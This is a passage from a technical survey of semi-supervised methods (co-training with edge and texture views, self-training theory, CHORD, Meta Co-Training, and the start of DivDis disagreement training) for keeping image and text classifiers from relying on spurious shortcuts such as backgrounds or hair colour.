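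A second problem with relying on different seeds is that the networks can later learn each other's rules, even if their errors are uncorrelated at first. Error correlation doesn't detect this because it describes the models at only one moment. Suppose one ordinary network uses the animal's outline and another uses the background. The outline network still receives the background, so it can learn the other network's rule when it trains on that network's pseudo-labels. A model that receives only edges can't easily do this, because its restricted input limits what it can learn from the other model.

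### What the restriction gains and costs

An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained models, can quickly test whether different errors are useful. On STL-10, Jain and colleagues combined a Canny model (56.3% accuracy) with a BagNet (52.0%) and reached 61.4%, the best result of any pair. Two Canny models reached 58.2%, and two standard networks reached 57.1%. Each pair's figure is the best of three ways of combining the predictions, so it slightly overstates the pair's accuracy.

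Diversity doesn't make up for weak models, though. On CIFAR-10, the Canny and BagNet pair had the least correlated errors and gained five points over its better member, but its 50.6% accuracy was below the 52.5% of a single standard network. The best pair combined a standard network with a Sobel model and reached 58.2%.

When labels are plentiful, the restrictions do more harm than good. The next table gives accuracies for models trained on all of CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. ImageNet is a dataset of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk here to 96 pixels.

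| Model or pair | Full CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 91.7% | 60.3% |
| BagNet | 90.5% | 52.6% |
| Sobel | 86.2% | 51.9% |
| Sobel and BagNet together | 92.3% | 59.4% |
| Two standard networks together | 92.8% | 63.4% |

On ImageNet, the shape and texture models together are less accurate than one unrestricted network. Their errors are also more correlated there than on the other datasets, though still less than those of two standard networks (0.453 against 0.653). Jain and colleagues conclude that future work should design better priors for each domain. These accuracies were measured on ordinary test sets, where the shortcuts still work. If the shortcuts fail on deployment data, it may be reasonable to give up a few points of ordinary accuracy.

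The restriction also has to be chosen for the particular shortcut. Edge detection removes colour, so it suits shortcuts such as a tint or hair colour. It is less obviously suited to scenery, because tree trunks and waves have edges too. In the MNIST-CIFAR images, the shortcut is the shape of a zero or a one, which an edge detector would preserve.

### Splitting one list of features

Many datasets describe each example by a long list of features, such as words or medical measurements, which can be divided between two models. Nigam and Ghani (2000), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, studied this for text. When the features had a natural independent split, algorithms that used it outperformed algorithms that didn't. When there was no natural split, co-training on a random one could still outperform algorithms that used no split. According to Wang and Zhou's summary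 of the result, random splits work when many features are redundant.

Redundancy has both benefits and drawbacks when there is a shortcut. If the shortcut is grass that fills much of a photograph, randomly splitting the pixels in half leaves plenty of grass in both halves, so two models trained on separate halves still share the shortcut.

Chen, Weinberger and Chen (2011), in *Automatic Feature Decomposition for Single View Co-training*, let training choose the split. They trained two linear classifiers with weights u and v, minimising roughly the larger of their two losses on the labelled data, under the constraint

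Σᵢ uᵢ² vᵢ² = 0

Each term is zero only if at least one classifier ignores feature i, so the two classifiers cannot use the same feature. A second constraint, an averaged version of Balcan and colleagues' expansion condition, requires enough unlabelled examples on which exactly one classifier is more than 80% confident.

Their first test used pairs of handwritten digits. In one class, the left digit was a one or two and the right a five or six. In the other, the left was a three or four and the right a seven or eight. The pairs were constructed so that the two digits were independent given the class, but the algorithm had no information about where one digit ended and the other began. With 2,000 labelled pairs, it almost exactly assigned the left digit's pixels to one classifier and the right digit's to the other. With only two labelled pairs, co-training on the learned splits had an average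 error of 3.99%, compared with 13.78% for random splits and 18.64% for training on the labelled pairs alone. The error with random splits also varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

The gain was smaller on real images. On Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 object categories, Chen and colleagues used five labelled images per category and 300 results per category from a web image search. They reached 29.2% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for the best earlier method. Random splits of the features did surprisingly well. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the features being very varied, since they were the outputs of 2,625 detectors for visual concepts.

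Neither constraint discourages the two classifiers from relying on the same shortcut. One requires both classifiers to do well on the labelled data, and when the background is completely correlated with the label, any feature that encodes the background helps them do so. The other, the expansion constraint, counts confident predictions whether or not they are correct.

### A test of the two assumptions

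Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, measured how far two views depart from Blum and Mitchell's two assumptions. δ₁ measures insufficiency. Classifiers trained on each view alone and on both together must all have accuracy above 1 − δ₁. δ₂ measures dependence between the views within each class. Classifiers trained to predict each feature of one view from the whole of the other must not beat always guessing that feature's most common value by more than δ₂. On the web pages from the 1998 co-training experiment, they found δ₁ = 0.12 and δ₂ = 0.15.

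They then split the features of 30 small datasets in several ways and ran co-training 20 times on each. A "win" means co-training significantly beat training on the labeled examples alone. The entropy split ranks the features by entropy, a measure of how varied their values are, and assigns them alternately to the two views. The search methods move features between views to minimize δ₁ + δ₂.

| How they split the features | Wins / ties / losses | Average δ₁ | Average δ₂ |
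| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 5 / 17 / 8 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| By entropy | 6 / 21 / 3 | 0.222 | 0.243 |
| Search from the entropy split | 8 / 19 / 3 | 0.205 | 0.130 |
| Search from 20 random splits | 13 / 16 / 1 | 0.230 | 0.040 |
| The same search, using only the small labelled set | 8 / 17 / 5 | 0.385 | 0.001 |

Among 600 random splits, co-training won whenever δ₁ was below 0.08 and δ₂ was below 0.22. All the splits below both thresholds came from two of the 30 datasets, so the thresholds are at best a rough guide.

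The better searches used labels for the whole dataset, and someone with that many labels doesn't need co-training. In the last row of the table, where the number of labels is realistic, the views look almost perfectly independent, because a handful of examples can't reveal a dependence. They look less sufficient for the same reason. Du and colleagues conclude that neither assumption can be checked reliably when labels are scarce, which is when co-training would be useful.

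When the background is completely correlated with the label, more labels from the same source won't help either. The background is constant within each labelled class, so δ₂ can't be used to detect that both views contain it.

### Pretrained networks as views

A newer option is to pass each image through two large pretrained networks and use each network's output as a view. In *Meta Co-Training*, Rothenberger and Diochnos (2023) did this with five networks, including CLIP, an image-and-text model, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. They froze the networks' weights and trained only small classifiers on the outputs.

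The first test, for sufficiency, used 10% of ImageNet's labels and a threshold of about 75% accuracy. DINOv2 passed with 82.7%, CLIP with 80.9% and EsViT with 75.8%. The other two networks, MAE and SwAV, reached only 48.5% and 32.6%.

To test whether the views were independent, they trained a small network to translate one view into another, such as predicting an image's DINOv2 features from its CLIP features. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the image's class from the translated features. The best of the 20 translations gave 0.156% accuracy, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They call this compelling evidence that the views are independent.

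It is more likely evidence that the translation failed. Suppose that CLIP features x₁ and DINOv2 features x₂ really were conditionally independent given the class y. The prediction of x₂ with the smallest squared error would then be

Σ_y P(y | x₁) × (average of x₂ over class y)

CLIP features identify the right class for more than 80% of images, so for most images this prediction lies close to the average DINOv2 vector of the right class. A linear classifier should easily recover the class from it. Even perfectly independent views should therefore score far above chance on this test, as long as both are sufficient. The classifiers in these experiments also seem to have been hard to train. On MAE features with 10% of the labels, a linear classifier scored 3.2%, while a small network scored 48.5%.

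Other work also makes it implausible that pretrained views are almost fully independent. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) reports that simple linear maps translate well between the features of many vision networks, though less well when they start from CLIP's features. However, *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that a linear map from DINOv2 to CLIP improved accuracy little or even reduced it sharply. That task was stricter, since the translated features also had to keep matching CLIP's text features. Pretrained views probably overlap a good deal but aren't interchangeable. A better test would stay within one class, as Du and colleagues' does, and measure whether the translation is more accurate than always predicting the class average.

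Meta Co-Training itself changes how the two models learn from each other. In ordinary co-training, a model's pseudo-labels don't depend on whether they help the other model. Here each step has two parts:

1. Each model labels a batch of unlabelled images from its own view, and the other model takes a training step on those labels.
2. Each model then checks whether the step improved its predictions on a labelled batch. If so, the model that supplied the pseudo-labels becomes more confident in them. If not, it becomes less confident.

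With 10% of ImageNet's labels, Meta Co-Training reached 85.8% accuracy, against 85.1% for ordinary co-training. Most of that difference comes from the views, because the 85.8% run joined four networks' outputs into two larger views. When both methods used CLIP and DINOv2 as their views, Meta Co-Training scored 85.2% and co-training 85.1%. The advantage was much larger on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, where Meta Co-Training scored 76.0% and co-training 59.7%. A weak view hurt both methods. Pairing DINOv2 with SwAV gave 77.3% with Meta Co-Training and 78.5% with co-training, both below DINOv2 alone.

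None of these experiments involved a known shortcut, and the method may not handle one well. Both networks see the whole photograph, so both views can include the background. The feedback in the second step also comes from labelled data, and if the background predicts the labels there, the feedback will favour a teacher that passes on background-based labels.

### Using several representations to find the exceptions

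Different representations can also help without co-training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, use them to find labelled examples that contradict a shortcut, such as cows on sand, when nobody has marked which examples do. Their method, CHORD, starts from an ordinary trained network, called the target, and retrains only its last layer. For images, the other views come from up to six frozen pretrained networks, plus a rescaled copy of the target's own features.

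1. In each view, compute the average feature vector, or centroid, of every class. Call an example atypical if it lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own. A cow on sand might lie closer to the camels.
2. Take only the resulting lists of typical and atypical examples back to the target's features. The feature spaces therefore never have to line up.
3. For each list, find the midpoint between the typical and atypical averages of each class. Then learn one scaling factor per feature, shared by all classes, that brings examples close to their class's midpoint. This shrinks the features on which typical and atypical cows differ.
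4. Keep an atypical example if it was also atypical in the target's own features and the scaling moves it back to its labelled class. If shrinking the sand-related features returns the desert cow to the cows, sand was probably what had displaced it.
5. Give each kept example a weight. Every view has the same total weight, divided equally among the classes in which it found examples, so an example that several views picked out tends to count for more.
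6. Retrain the last layer on batches that are half kept examples, drawn according to weight, and half typical ones. The extra networks play no further part.

The fourth step accounts for the possibility that an atypical example is just blurred or oddly posed. The next table gives worst-group accuracy. The MultiNLI task is to classify how two sentences are related, with negation words as the shortcut. The CivilComments task is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and CheXpert consists of chest X-rays. The last column shows results for a method that trains directly on the group labels.

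| Dataset | Ordinary training | CHORD | Training with group labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.2% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| CheXpert | 31.2% | 71.4% | 74.5% |

Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.8% on CelebA and from 89.8% to 81.6% on CheXpert. The CivilComments comparison looks odd because the competing methods cluster near either 70% or 80%, which may reflect different evaluation set-ups more than different methods.

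Li and colleagues also measured what each view adds on CelebA. With the target's features alone, worst-group accuracy was 84.3%. Adding any one pretrained network raised it to between 86.3% and 87.8%, and using all six gave 89.1%. Barlow Twins, a network trained without labels, helped least when added alone, yet removing it from the full set lowered accuracy the most, by 2.2 points. Removing SwAV made no real difference. A view's value depends on which other views are present, so testing candidates one at a time can be misleading.

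As a control, Li and colleagues replaced all six networks' lists with random ones of the same size. Accuracy fell to 75.3%, well below the target alone, so the content of the lists matters. But in a separate experiment, adding one random list to the target raised accuracy from 82.4% to as much as 83.8%, so a one-point gain from an extra view is not evidence that the view contains anything useful.

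A view can also come from a text network. Li and colleagues had a model write captions for the CelebA photographs, then used a text network to turn the captions into features. This gained 1.5 points over the target alone. Someone who suspects a particular shortcut could ask for captions that mention it.

CHORD needs labelled exceptions to the spurious correlation, but no unlabelled data. Li and colleagues fit every step after the initial training on the validation images, using class labels but no group labels. In Waterbirds, those images are balanced between backgrounds, so exceptions are plentiful. If class and background were perfectly correlated, there would be no labelled exceptions, such as a cow on sand. The method also assumes that the target's frozen features still contain enough information about the animal, and it can use only examples that those features already misplace.

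### Checking a pair of views before training

The most direct check is to measure how often two models fail together, especially on examples that contradict the suspected shortcut. Ordinary test data can hide these shared failures because it may contain few such examples. Suppose two models each mislabel 60% of the animals on the wrong ground and 5% of the rest, and their errors are otherwise independent. If 5% of the test photographs show an animal on the wrong ground, the correlation between the models' errors is only 0.20, not far from the values for shape and texture models. If half of the photographs do, the correlation rises to 0.34.

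The two models' errors would have zero correlation within the contradicting photographs, even though both models rely heavily on the background, because the shortcut doesn't vary within this group. It therefore helps to also count the photographs that both models get wrong. In the example, these make up 36% of the contradicting photographs, and neither model can correct the other on them. If one model used only outlines and was wrong 10% of the time, the share would be 6%. About a hundred labelled photographs are enough to distinguish 36% from 6%.

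Results on CelebA faces show how much the choice of test examples matters when comparing views. Jain and colleagues self-trained an edge-based Canny model and a BagNet to predict gender where hair colour was the shortcut, then trained a standard network on each one's pseudo-labels. The Canny-trained and BagNet-trained networks scored 96.2% and 96.3% on non-blond men, who fit the shortcut, but 77.3% and 35.4% on non-blond women, who contradict it. Only the results for non-blond women show that the edge view resists the shortcut. Blond men also contradict it, but the test set has only 180 of them, so accuracies for that group are uncertain by about five points either way.

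All this requires knowing which examples contradict the shortcut, and nobody knows that for the tumour images in Camelyon17. Unlabelled images don't provide this information, because they show where two models disagree but not where both are wrong in the same way. Labelled images from one more hospital would partly help, since they can expose a shared shortcut that fails at that hospital, but not one that works there and fails at another.

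## Training the models on each other's labels

Two models that fail on different photographs can supply labels for each other's mistakes. Jain and colleagues turned this idea into a training procedure for two networks with different feature priors, adapted from the 1998 co-training algorithm:

1. Train each model on the labelled examples alone.
2. Have both models label every unlabelled example.
3. Make a list of pseudo-labelled examples for each class. The models take turns, each adding the example that it most confidently assigns to that class and has not yet added. Stop when the list holds a set number of different examples.
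4. Retrain both models on the labelled examples and all the lists together, starting from their current weights.
5. Discard the lists, raise the set number and return to step 2. In the first round, or era, the lists have room for 5% of the unlabelled data. Each era adds another 5%, so the twentieth covers all of it.
6. Train a standard network from scratch on the labelled examples and the final lists.

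For self-training they ran the same steps with a single model, so a comparison of the two shows what the other model adds.

In their slides, Jain and colleagues give a small example that leaves out the separate lists for each class. The shape model's most confident labels are "bird" (0.99) and "deer" (0.95), and the texture model's are "dog" (0.98) and "car" (0.90). These four go into the pool, while both models' "cat" labels (0.82 and 0.80) are left for a later era.

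### Confidence, schedule and conflicting labels

Starting with the most confident pseudo-labels, which are usually the most accurate, probably also helps against a shortcut. If the patch model uses both an animal's coat and the ground, it will be most confident when the two agree, as with a cow on grass, so its early labels will mostly go to photographs that fit the shortcut. The outline model's confidence doesn't depend on the ground, so if the unlabelled photographs are balanced, about half of its early labels will go to animals on the wrong ground. Most of the early labels on desert cows will therefore come from the outline model.

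Each model ranks only its own predictions, so a probability of 0.9 from one network is never compared with 0.8 from the other. This matters because a network that relies on a shortcut can be very confident. The drawback is that a weak model adds about as many examples to the pool as a strong one.

Both models relabel everything in each era, so an early wrong label can disappear later, whereas in the 1998 algorithm a pseudo-labelled page stayed in the training set. The equal quota for each class stops the pool from filling up with whichever class is easiest, but it suits only data with classes of roughly equal size. If nine in ten unlabelled animals were cows, filling the "camel" quota would eventually require labelling cows as camels.

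The two models can also put the same photograph on different lists, and the procedure keeps both labels. Suppose the unlabelled photographs are balanced, the outline model is always right, and the patch model currently uses only the background. If the pool contains both models' labels for every photograph, the outline rule and the background rule each match 75% of the labels, so the labels alone don't favour either rule.

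The tie breaks because the models see different things. The outline model can't tell a cow on grass from a cow on sand. Across all cows it gets three "cow" labels for every "camel" label, so it gives every cow a 75% chance of being a cow and classifies all of them correctly. The patch model can see the ground. It becomes certain about cows on grass, where the labels agree, but on desert cows it gets one label of each kind. If p is the probability it gives to "cow", its loss on such a photograph is

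−log p − log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 1/2. In the next era, desert cows are at the bottom of the patch model's ranking, while the outline model still labels them "cow", so the pool shifts towards the animal. This sketch assumes that neither network memorises individual photographs, and it isn't something that Jain and colleagues measured.

### Accuracy without a shortcut

On ordinary CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labelled images, the final network reached 74.25% accuracy after co-training with Sobel and BagNet, compared with 65.10% for two standard networks. Most of the gain came during co-training itself. The BagNet rose from 42.2% to 73.9%, whereas self-training took it only to 53.9%. Averaging the best pair of self-trained models also did worse, reaching 67.5%.

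The advantage depends on labels being scarce. Jain and colleagues varied the number of labels on STL-10:

| Labelled images | Two standard networks | Canny and BagNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| 2,000 | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| 3,000 | 74.9% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 | 78.9% | 77.4% |

The last two differences are within the margin of error. The paper's explanation for the trend is that models with plenty of labels learn reliable rules on their own. A smaller unlabelled set may also contribute. STL-10 has only 5,000 training images, and 500 of them were used for validation, so the unlabelled set presumably shrank from 3,500 images to 500 as the number of labels grew. Neither explanation applies to complete correlation, where extra labels from the same source don't make the shortcut any less predictive.

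### The tinted photographs and the CelebA faces

In both shortcut tests, the shortcut is completely correlated with the label only in the labelled data. The table gives test accuracy. Random guessing would give 10% on tinted STL-10, and predicting from hair colour alone would give about 50% on CelebA.

| Model | Tinted STL-10, labels only | Tinted STL-10, self-trained | Tinted STL-10, co-trained | CelebA, labels only | CelebA, self-trained | CelebA, co-trained |
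| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 14.0% | 17.6% | – | 67.1% | 71.6% | – |
| Canny | 56.0% | 57.3% | 57.7% | 80.9% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| BagNet | 13.1% | 13.5% | 55.3% | 69.4% | 64.9% | 91.4% |
| New standard network, trained on Canny's labels | – | 57.8% | – | – | 86.6% | – |
| New standard network, trained on the pair's labels | – | – | 57.9% | – | – | 92.0% |

On the tinted photographs, co-training raised the BagNet from 13.5% to 55.3%. This is strong evidence that pseudo-labels from a model that can't easily use a shortcut can reduce another model's reliance on it.

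Co-training barely improved the classifier here, though. The final network scored 57.85%, and a network trained on the self-trained Canny model's labels scored 57.81%. Anyone who knew that the edge model was safe could have left out the BagNet, which started barely above chance and so had almost nothing to add. The tint also still lowered accuracy, since the same pair reached 67.3% on the untinted version of the dataset.

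On CelebA both models improved, and the final network's error was 8.0%, against 13.5% with Canny's labels alone. The BagNet's accuracy started at 69.4%, well above what hair colour alone can give, so it must already have been using other features of the face. Jain and colleagues attribute the Canny model's improvement to these features. The BagNet ended up more accurate than the Canny model. Replacing Canny with Sobel gave similar results, with final accuracies of 57.6% on the tinted photographs and 91.0% on the faces.

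The next table breaks down the CelebA results by group. Its four rows are for standard networks trained on pseudo-labels from the named models. In the labelled data, every woman is blond and no man is.

| Source of the pseudo-labels | Blond women (2,480) | Non-blond women (9,767) | Blond men (180) | Non-blond men (7,535) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, self-trained | 97.8% | 47.1% | 55.6% | 95.9% |
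| BagNet, self-trained | 97.3% | 35.4% | 41.7% | 96.3% |
| Canny, self-trained | 94.4% | 77.3% | 78.3% | 96.2% |
| Canny and BagNet, co-trained | 96.9% | 86.7% | 79.4% | 97.5% |

Co-training beats the self-trained Canny model by 5.4 points overall. About 4.6 of those points come from non-blond women, partly because they make up almost half of the test set. Among the 180 blond men, co-training classifies two more correctly. Worst-group accuracy rises only from 77.3% to 79.4%, which is within the margin of error for such a small group. The improvement over the standard network is much larger, so the edge view probably provides most of the protection and co-training adds to it.

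### Why averaging the two models fails

Self-training the Canny model and the BagNet separately, then combining their predictions, gave 48.3% on the tinted photographs, well below the 57.3% of the Canny model alone. On CelebA it gave 84.1%, against 85.7% for Canny. Each combined result is the best from three ways of combining the models. The worst way, which uses how highly each model ranks an example among its own predictions, gave 39.9% on the tinted photographs and 72.8% on CelebA.

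Suppose the outline model gives the desert cow an 80% chance of being a cow, while the background model gives it a 99% chance of being a camel. The average probability of "cow" is 40.5%, so the averaged prediction is "camel". Averaging works well when a model's mistakes have low confidence, but a shortcut produces confident mistakes. Averaging also leaves the background model unchanged, while co-training updates its weights so that it eventually gives a different answer on the desert cow.

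### When the unlabelled data have the same shortcut

All of this depends on unlabelled examples that contradict the shortcut. To test what happens without them, Jain and colleagues replaced the 4,000 balanced CelebA faces with 2,000 blond women and 2,000 non-blond men, keeping the test set the same.

| Model | Balanced unlabelled faces | Unlabelled faces with complete correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
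| Standard, self-trained | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| BagNet, self-trained | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| Canny, self-trained | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| BagNet, co-trained | 91.4% | 76.5% |
| Canny, co-trained | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| New standard network, trained on the pair's labels | 92.0% | 78.5% |

The final network's accuracy falls to 78.5%, below the 80.9% that the Canny model reached before training on any unlabelled faces. Step 6 probably caused the drop. The new network's input includes hair colour, which agrees with most of the pseudo-labels, so training encourages the network to rely on it. The same step lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 76.6% when the labels came from the self-trained Canny model. Someone who suspects that their unlabelled data are skewed should keep the co-trained edge model and skip step 6.

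Co-training still raised the BagNet from 69.4% to 76.5%, although no face in either dataset contradicted the shortcut. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the Canny model's errors. When it labels a blond woman "male", perhaps because of the shape of her face, the BagNet can't use hair colour to fit that label and has to use something else. It is odd but believable that the wrong pseudo-labels helped here.

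Self-training worked better on the skewed faces than on the balanced ones for both the standard network and the BagNet. A model that relies on hair colour gives nearly all the skewed faces the correct label. On the balanced faces, it labels many blond men "female" and then trains on those mistakes. The balanced faces, which co-training needs, can therefore harm such a model when it labels them alone.

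### When self-training is enough

In this self-reinforcement, called confirmation bias, a model's pseudo-labels pass its undesirable features on to the next round of training. But Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that self-training can remove a spurious feature without a second model.

They study a linear classifier with the score

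w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

where x₁ holds the features that determine the label and x₂ the spurious ones. A positive score means "cow" and a negative one "camel". In the unlabelled data, x₂ is Gaussian noise with no relation to the label or to x₁. Self-training pushes scores away from zero by minimising the average of e^(−|score|), while holding the overall length of the weights fixed. Nothing in this loss mentions the shortcut, so it isn't obvious why w₂ should shrink.

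A simplified example shows how training can reduce the weight a model gives to the ground. Suppose the animal alone gives a photograph a score of 2, and the ground adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. Without the ground, the loss is e^(−2), or 0.135. With it, the average loss is (e^(−1) + e^(−3))/2, or 0.209. Lowering the score by 1 increases the loss more than raising it by 1 decreases the loss, so training reduces the ground's weight.

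Now suppose the animal's score is 0. The loss is 1 without the ground and e^(−1), or 0.368, with it, so training increases the weight on the ground. The overall result depends on how many photographs are of each kind, and the theorem's conditions guarantee that enough of them have clear scores from the animal:

- The true features fall into well-separated clusters, and each cluster has a single, smooth peak.
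- The starting classifier is fairly accurate on the unlabelled data. It gives substantial weight to the true features, and the shortcut contributes little to the variation in its scores.

Under these conditions, the weight on the shortcut falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps that grows only with log(1/ε). Chen and colleagues show that without smooth clusters, this weight can instead increase, even when the classifier starts out accurate. Suppose most photographs have extremely high scores and a few have scores near zero. The high-scoring photographs have almost no effect on the weights because their loss is already close to zero. The few photographs with scores near zero then determine the direction of the update, and they increase the weight on the shortcut.

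Their experiments used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. On CelebA, with gender as the label and hair colour as the shortcut, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. On coloured handwritten digits, where colour matched the digit's class with probability 0.95 in the labelled data, accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. When they increased that probability to 0.97, accuracy started at 72%, and self-training lowered it to 67%.

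In a two-class version of the digits, self-training corrected 349 of 10,000 test predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong. For more than 90% of the test digits, the average score kept its sign, moved further from zero and became less affected by colour, as the theory predicted.

These results are compatible with those of Jain and colleagues. Their standard network and BagNet started at 67% and 69% on CelebA, which indicates that they relied heavily on hair colour. Their Canny model started at 80.9% and self-training improved it to 85.7%, similar to the rise from 81% to 88% in the other experiment. The data and the training differ, so the similarity may be partly luck. Starting accuracy also doesn't perfectly predict whether self-training will help, since the standard network gained a few points too. Still, the results suggest that self-training works when the model already relies mostly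 on the right features, and that co-training can help when one of the two models doesn't.

When the two views in co-training are conditionally independent given the label, one model's mistakes act as random noise in the other's training labels. In self-training, the model's mistakes depend on the same input it trains on, so it can easily learn to repeat them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, show both outcomes in a single model where the spurious features correlate completely with the labels in the labelled data. In the unlabelled data the spurious features are again noise, with spread σ, and γ is the margin by which the true feature separates the classes. Starting from ordinary training, self-training reaches almost perfect accuracy if γ is at least σ. If γ is less than about half of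 σ, and σ is at least 1, accuracy falls to about 50%. The change between these outcomes was abrupt in their simulations. In their main example, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and 20 spurious features, ordinary training gives about 52% accuracy and self-training lowers this slightly.

They also suggest contrastive pretraining as a better starting point. Before using any labels, a network learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, such as two crops, and different features to other images. In their theoretical model, this strengthens the true feature relative to the spurious one if the spurious one varies enough in the unlabelled data. Some reliance on the spurious feature remains, which self-training can then remove.

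On eight real benchmarks, Garg and colleagues report these average accuracies on the new data:

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 48.9% |
| Self-training | 57.0% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 62.4% |
| Contrastive pretraining, then self-training | 67.6% |

The labelled and unlabelled data in these benchmarks differ in many ways, so the gains may not come from dropping a shortcut. A practical advantage of contrastive pretraining over co-training with feature priors is that nobody has to guess the shortcut to choose a view.

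### How co-training fails

The most serious failure occurs when both models confidently make the same mistake. Step 3 gives that mistake extra weight, because a photograph that both models choose goes on the list twice.

Choosing only confident labels doesn't prevent this. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) studies models that continue to train on unlabelled examples during use. It reports that in the worst group of Waterbirds, the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate. Heat maps showed that the confident wrong predictions relied more on the background and the confident correct ones more on the bird. Adaptation methods that relied on confidence made the model less accurate in this group than it was before adaptation.

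*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* adds a second test for each pseudo-label. The method cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and measures how far the probability of the pseudo-label falls. If the probability of "camel" barely falls when the animal is in pieces, the background probably produced the label, and the method leaves the image out of training. A co-training procedure could apply the same filter to its pool. Like an edge view, the filter relies on a person's judgement that shape is the feature to trust.

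Models can also become too alike before they have corrected each other. *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition* (2018) describes two networks that collapsed into each other after about 400 passes through a dataset of house numbers, and reports that such a collapse significantly lowered validation accuracy. In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019), the difference between two co-trained networks approached zero after 350 passes, and co-training had become self-training. Both papers keep the networks different by using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Each network trains on examples designed to fool the other, so the two don't end up with the same weaknesses.

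Different inputs and architectures also slow the convergence. For models that label every pixel of an image, *Diverse Cotraining Makes Strong Semi-Supervised Segmentor* (2023) found that pairs sharing most of their network became the most alike, while pairs with different architectures and input types stayed more diverse. Jain and colleagues saw the correlation between their shape and texture models rise during co-training, but it levelled off lower than it did for two standard networks. Some convergence is desirable, since two models that have both learned the right rule will agree. It becomes a problem if they agree before the examples that contradict the shortcut have had any effect on training. The experiments on collapse used ordinary datasets, so they don't show how often this happens when the data contains a shortcut.

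A weak partner is a smaller but common problem. On CIFAR-10, co-training Canny with Sobel gave a final accuracy of 65.3%, compared with 68.5% for two Sobel models. The Canny model started at 45%, and because the models took turns, it filled about half the pool. A weak model can still be worth including if it is right where the other is wrong. The BagNet started even lower, at 42%, but was the best partner for Sobel, probably because its errors had much less in common with Sobel's than Canny's did.

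### Pretrained models

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and Jain and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. No one seems to have tested two-way co-training of large pretrained models on data with a known shortcut.

The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, whose pretrained students learned from a fixed teacher. Retraining on the student's most confident examples improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 cases. The three exceptions all involved MAE, a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and all had a biased teacher with balanced unlabelled data. In that setting on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 8.6 points higher with the confident subset than with all the examples. The loss function that tolerates wrong labels added only 2.4 points. Jain and colleagues' procedure uses all the unlabelled data by its last era, so stopping earlier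 might be worthwhile, at least when both models are suspect.

Other recent methods train pretrained models together to cope with scarce labels. *Toward Stable Semi-Supervised Remote Sensing Segmentation via Co-Guidance and Co-Fusion* (2025) pairs CLIP with DINO so that errors in the pseudo-labels accumulate less. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025), a large language model labels the texts and two smaller classifiers train on them. When the classifiers are unsure about a text, one gives it a high weight and the other a low weight. This keeps the classifiers different, but if the language model relied on a shortcut, such as treating every text with a negation as negative, both would train on labels affected by that shortcut.

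Zhang and Hsu (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization*, address a known shortcut in locating industrial smoke in images when the training labels indicate only whether smoke is present. Since smoke usually appears with a chimney, a classifier can succeed by finding the chimney. They noticed that a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another, often highlighted the wrong objects but drew sharp boundaries. A convolutional network, which builds up from local patterns, was better at separating smoke from chimneys but blurred the edges. They trained the two to produce similar internal features, without exchanging pseudo-labels, and report better results than earlier methods on their own smoke dataset. The difference between the views came from the architectures alone,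 and the method did not require removing the chimney from either model's input.

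## Training models to disagree on unlabelled data

Co-training requires someone to build a view that excludes the shortcut, such as edges without colour. Diversification instead gives every model the whole photograph and penalises a second model for agreeing with the first on unlabelled photographs. This pushes the second model away from whatever feature the first uses. For example, if the first model classifies by background and mislabels a cow in a desert, the second can reduce its penalty by labelling it "cow".

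Lee and colleagues call their version DivDis. At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues developed a similar method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). The main difference is that DivDis trains models to make unrelated predictions, while D-BAT trains them to make opposite ones.

### Heads that make unrelated predictions

DivDis trains a single network with several heads. These are output layers that share the rest of the network, and each makes its own prediction. Most of the experiments use two heads. The training loss is

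Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. L_xent is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, so every head has to fit the labelled photographs. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much one head's label reveals about the other's:

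L_MI = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

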